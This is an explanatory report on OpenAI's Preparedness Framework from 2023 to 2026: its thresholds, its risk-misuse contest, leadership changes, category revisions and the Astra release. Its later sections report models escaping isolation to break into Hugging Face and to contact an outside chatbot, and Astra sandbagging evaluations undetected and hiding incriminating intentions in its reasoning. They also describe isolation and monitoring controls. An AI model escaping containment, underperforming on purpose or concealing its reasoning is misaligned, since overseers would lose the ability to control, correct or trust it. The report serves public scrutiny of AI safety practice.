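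The most serious problem was probably how OpenAI would lower a score. If a model failed a test for dangerous biology, the company could go back to an earlier stage of training, change the data a little, and repeat this until the model passed. SaferAI warned that such changes tend to be shallow and that the method selects for models that are good at passing the tests, perhaps including deceptive ones. Mowshowitz found a similar weakness in OpenAI's sample scorecard, where safeguards reduced a model's political persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article. If the safeguard only makes the model refuse political requests, the model can still persuade people of everything else. Lower thresholds would not help much if OpenAI could get back under them this easily. Akash asked the company to give examples of safeguards it would consider sufficient, or to admit that it knew of none.

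Several readers wanted more people to be able to stop a release. Mowshowitz thought the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board should all have to agree to a risky step. He cited the space shuttle *Challenger*, which managers launched despite warnings from engineers who could only advise. Akash proposed a veto for the SAG's chair and the head of Preparedness. A commenter replied that a veto changes who gets the job, and that a cautious person without a veto might be better than a compliant one who has a veto but never uses it. This is a fair point, since OpenAI's leadership would make the appointments.

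OpenAI's staff do not seem to have publicly answered the objection to the thresholds at the time. Tejal Patwardhan, of the Preparedness team, wrote that it was cool for the lab that made ChatGPT to "ship so hard on safety", a description Mowshowitz was not ready to accept. The closest answer is in the framework itself, where OpenAI described its levels from Medium to Critical as speculative and promised to keep refining them.

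### The Preparedness Challenge

The contest ran until 31 December 2023, and for most of that time the team was still writing the framework. Entrants had to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to four of the company's models: Whisper (speech transcription), Voice (speech generation), GPT-4V (image interpretation) and DALL-E 3 (image generation). The entry form, OpenAI's *Preparedness Challenge*, asked them to consider "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse of the model". It gave the example of tricking workers at critical infrastructure sites into installing malware that would shut down the power grid.

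Entrants answered first in at most 20 words and then in at most 100, and could link to a PDF of up to three pages. The second half of the form was more like a job application. Entrants had to imagine that they had joined the Preparedness team and, among other things, outline an experiment to measure, ethically and legally, how feasible and severe the misuse they had described would be. A forum reader copied this question, including its typing error, under a recruiting post by leopold, an OpenAI employee, and joked that at least a human had written it.

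OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. It graded them on technical rigour, clarity, uniqueness and the scale of the potential damage. OpenAI had asked for a probable scenario on the entry form, but did not include likelihood in its published criteria. The best entries included proofs of concept and showed what an attacker would gain by using AI.

OpenAI announced ten winners of $25,000 each in API credits but named only nine. It introduced the list as "some of" the top ten, so the omission was probably deliberate. Perhaps the tenth winner wanted to stay anonymous, or the idea was too dangerous to describe. The nine ideas included stopping people from getting medical care, interfering with a patient's dose, causing a financial crisis, disrupting flights by radio, finding targets for blackmail, working out classified information, and running ransomware attacks, in which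 criminals disable a victim's computers and demand payment.

About 70% of entrants stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, for instance in online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. None of the nine published descriptions mentions any of these, though some of the schemes might well involve persuasion. One would expect this omission, since the contest rewarded uniqueness and most entrants had raised the same idea.

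The 70% figure is weak evidence about how dangerous persuasion is. The entrants were self-selected and may worry about different things than spies or virologists do. OpenAI also steered them by putting persuasion first in its list of risks, offering tools for speaking, writing and making pictures, and using an example in which an attacker talks workers into something. A contest about models connected to laboratory equipment might have produced a majority for biology. The figure shows which misuse came most easily to mind, and it is a little more striking because entrants had a reason to avoid obvious ideas.

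A contest is better at finding individual dangers. One working attack is enough to show a danger, even if the entrant who demonstrates it is unrepresentative. OpenAI said that the exercise had revealed new types of risk and would improve its testing, and that it was studying AI's effect on persuasiveness. But it removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, which Mowshowitz criticised in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

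The company had also promised to publish novel ideas and entries. It published the nine ideas, in one line each, but apparently none of the entries. Keeping a working plan for crashing planes private is reasonable, but OpenAI could have foreseen the problem before making the promise. At least one entrant put his own submission online, in *OpenAI Preparedness Challenge* (2023).

OpenAI had committed only to looking for candidates among the best entrants, and it does not seem to have announced any hires from the contest. At least two of the named winners work elsewhere. Chris Cundy, who proposed identifying private information that people discuss or release in public settings, is a research scientist at FAR.AI, according to his profile there. Claudia Biancotti, who proposed the financial crisis scenario, is a director at the Bank of Italy, according to ProMarket's *Claudia Biancotti*.

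## The team and its commitments from 2024 to 2026

Madry led the Preparedness team for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it, days before US senators wrote to Altman with concerns about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the politics and economics of AI, that the move was particularly alarming because Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had described the India test in June, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who thought mainly about AGI safety and preparedness.

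### Changes of leadership

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Madry, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. Quiñonero Candela left the post in about March 2025 and became, as he put it, an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. This became public about three weeks later, through his LinkedIn page. OpenAI then told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the SAG had taken over all safety governance. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the SAG, and the position was to rotate every year.

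OpenAI seems to have had no head of preparedness for the rest of 2025. In late December, Altman advertised the post at $555,000 a year plus equity and warned that it would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*).

Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, became OpenAI's head of preparedness in February 2026 and held the job for about five months. Altman called him by far the best candidate and planned to make changes across the company with him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work to do "and not much time to do it!"

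In July OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one vice-president, Mia Glaese. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left and Saachi Jain had replaced him on an interim basis. Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* that Agarwal left the same month.

### Did OpenAI disband the team?

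Also in July, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among existing teams.

OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a reply added to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

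The newspaper and OpenAI agree that different senior people are responsible for different subjects, but disagree about whether these people still belong to a Preparedness team. OpenAI's reply named no head of the team, and Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The newspaper's account fits the known facts better if a team needs its own head and staff, but OpenAI has a point if it is enough that people still do the work and answer to one executive, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The company had also spread the work over several teams in 2025, before hiring a new head.

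Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the reorganisation. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that the company's technical advances required stronger safeguards and that the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The Next Web gave an argument for this view, which is that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that its members may not know the models as well as the people who build them.

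The argument for a separate team is that one group should assess all the risks together, and that the people who judge a model should not work for those who want to release it. Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team until 2024, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of shiny products. Under the old structure, the team supplied the evidence, the SAG advised and the leadership decided, so The Next Web overstated the team's role when it argued that a named team owned the decision that a model had become too dangerous. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI lost an independent source of evidence, though the team had no veto.

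Brockman doesn't address that loss in his argument. Although the engineers who build a model probably know best where to look for problems, they also have the most reason to hope they don't find any.

On August 7, about a week after the team's reported disbandment, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was developing. It is reassuring that someone at OpenAI was still checking models for dangerous capabilities. But the announcement is only weak evidence that the new structure works, because the old team may have designed the tests.

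### Evaluations and a dropped promise

OpenAI has largely kept its promise to run evaluations. In January 2024 it published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, the Preparedness team's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack more than the internet alone did. The team recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the biologists among them used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

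The participants wrote answers to tasks covering the whole process, from choosing an agent to releasing it. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. The differences were not statistically significant, but each arm had only about 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested planning on paper, which is easier than making anything in a laboratory.

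By June 2025 OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had already published preparedness findings for several systems, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5. It was also relying more on automated tests because it now improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not very fair and that the company's practices were still rigorous. Automated tests can be fast and good, but a study like the one on biological threats takes longer than a few days. OpenAI said experts would still examine some capabilities in depth.

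Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad overall that the company had revised the framework in April 2025, but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He pointed out that OpenAI had dropped the beta's promise to test copies of its models retrained for dangerous tasks, such as bioengineering. Someone who steals a model can retrain it too, so testing only the ordinary version may understate the danger. "Quietly" also seems fair, since OpenAI did not mention the change when it announced the revision.

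### What happened to the four categories

In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI divided dangerous capabilities into tracked categories, for which it had mature tests and safeguards, and research categories, for which it was still developing tests and working out how the harm might occur. Cybersecurity was the only one of the four October 2023 categories that remained fully tracked.

| Category in 2023 | Treatment from April 2025 |
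|---|---|
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research |
| Autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; ARA and long-range autonomy under research |

To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it based the new list on these criteria, but its announcement did not say which of them persuasion failed. It most likely failed the last, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it. That reasoning applies better to election campaigns than to persuading a single official to give up secrets, which can cause harm within hours.

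OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may work well against ordinary propaganda. But the framework no longer set a level of persuasiveness that would block a release, even though about 70% of entrants in OpenAI's own contest had raised persuasion as a danger.

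Persuasion partly returned as a subject in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document covers harmful manipulation, which is close to persuasion, but OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework still leaves persuasion out.

OpenAI's research categories, which it studied but did not track, also included "undermining safeguards". The Hugging Face incident, one of the most serious failures of 2026, arguably belongs in that category.

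### Revisions of the policy

OpenAI has kept using and revising the Preparedness Framework, as it promised in 2023. In 2025 it reduced the four risk levels to two, High and Critical. High capabilities could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical capabilities could open new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to deploy a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and requires such safeguards during development if a model is Critical. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

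This is easier to follow than the beta's double scoring, but it leaves more to judgement, because two careful people could disagree about when a risk is sufficiently small.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity became more sensible. The beta's definition required a model to break into all software, but the version that OpenAI applied to Astra refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

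The most controversial addition lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. These are real limits, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them, and would do so under competitive pressure.

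The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, gave OpenAI a C in its 2026 safety index. Its reviewers wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. Alignment concerns how a model tends to behave rather than the capabilities that the framework's tracked categories measure. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August under new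 safety and security requirements.

OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and promised to develop the policy further. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company was also working on a framework for this. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

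### System cards and the Superalignment pledge

OpenAI has a good record of publishing system cards for its most powerful models, but is less consistent with the others. On 14 April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a card. The company told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", so it would not publish one. It had also released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card. In that card, OpenAI called the product a frontier model.

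OpenAI's reply that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model holds only if "frontier" means the strongest models at the time of release. OpenAI already had stronger models in April 2025, but its July 2023 commitment to publish reports compared new models with those of July 2023. GPT-4.1 probably qualified, because it was better at coding and following instructions than GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4. Obsolete noted that OpenAI had also committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety evaluations, and had called system cards "a key part" of its accountability before the British summit.

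OpenAI did worse on its pledge to give the Superalignment team 20% of its mid-2023 computing power. The team never received what OpenAI had promised, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete cited. The pledge should have become easier to keep over time, because the promised amount was fixed while the company's total computing power was growing. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year programme, after both of its leaders left.

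In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. This monitoring is an ongoing part of controlling current models and does not replace research on aligning much more capable ones.

### How the policy affects releases

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened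 a file.

OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

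The policy clearly changed how OpenAI handled Astra, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough. It disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating intentions in its written reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found Astra better aligned overall, but the release depended on monitoring as one of its safeguards.

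OpenAI described its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. A model moves from research to use by staff to public release, and it must pass a safety review before each new stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the SAG may review decisions at every stage, with oversight from the board committee. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short. It publishes a system card for its most advanced models before public release, and it has outsiders test the most capable ones.

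During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and can cut off their output within 35 seconds of a person ordering a stop. On 20 September a model in training got around the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. In August the company had said that staff should pause work after the most serious alerts if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, staff took longer than the policy allowed. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

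Outsiders have also gained more access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This could answer some of the doubts about a company assessing its own models, provided the assessors can publish unwelcome findings.
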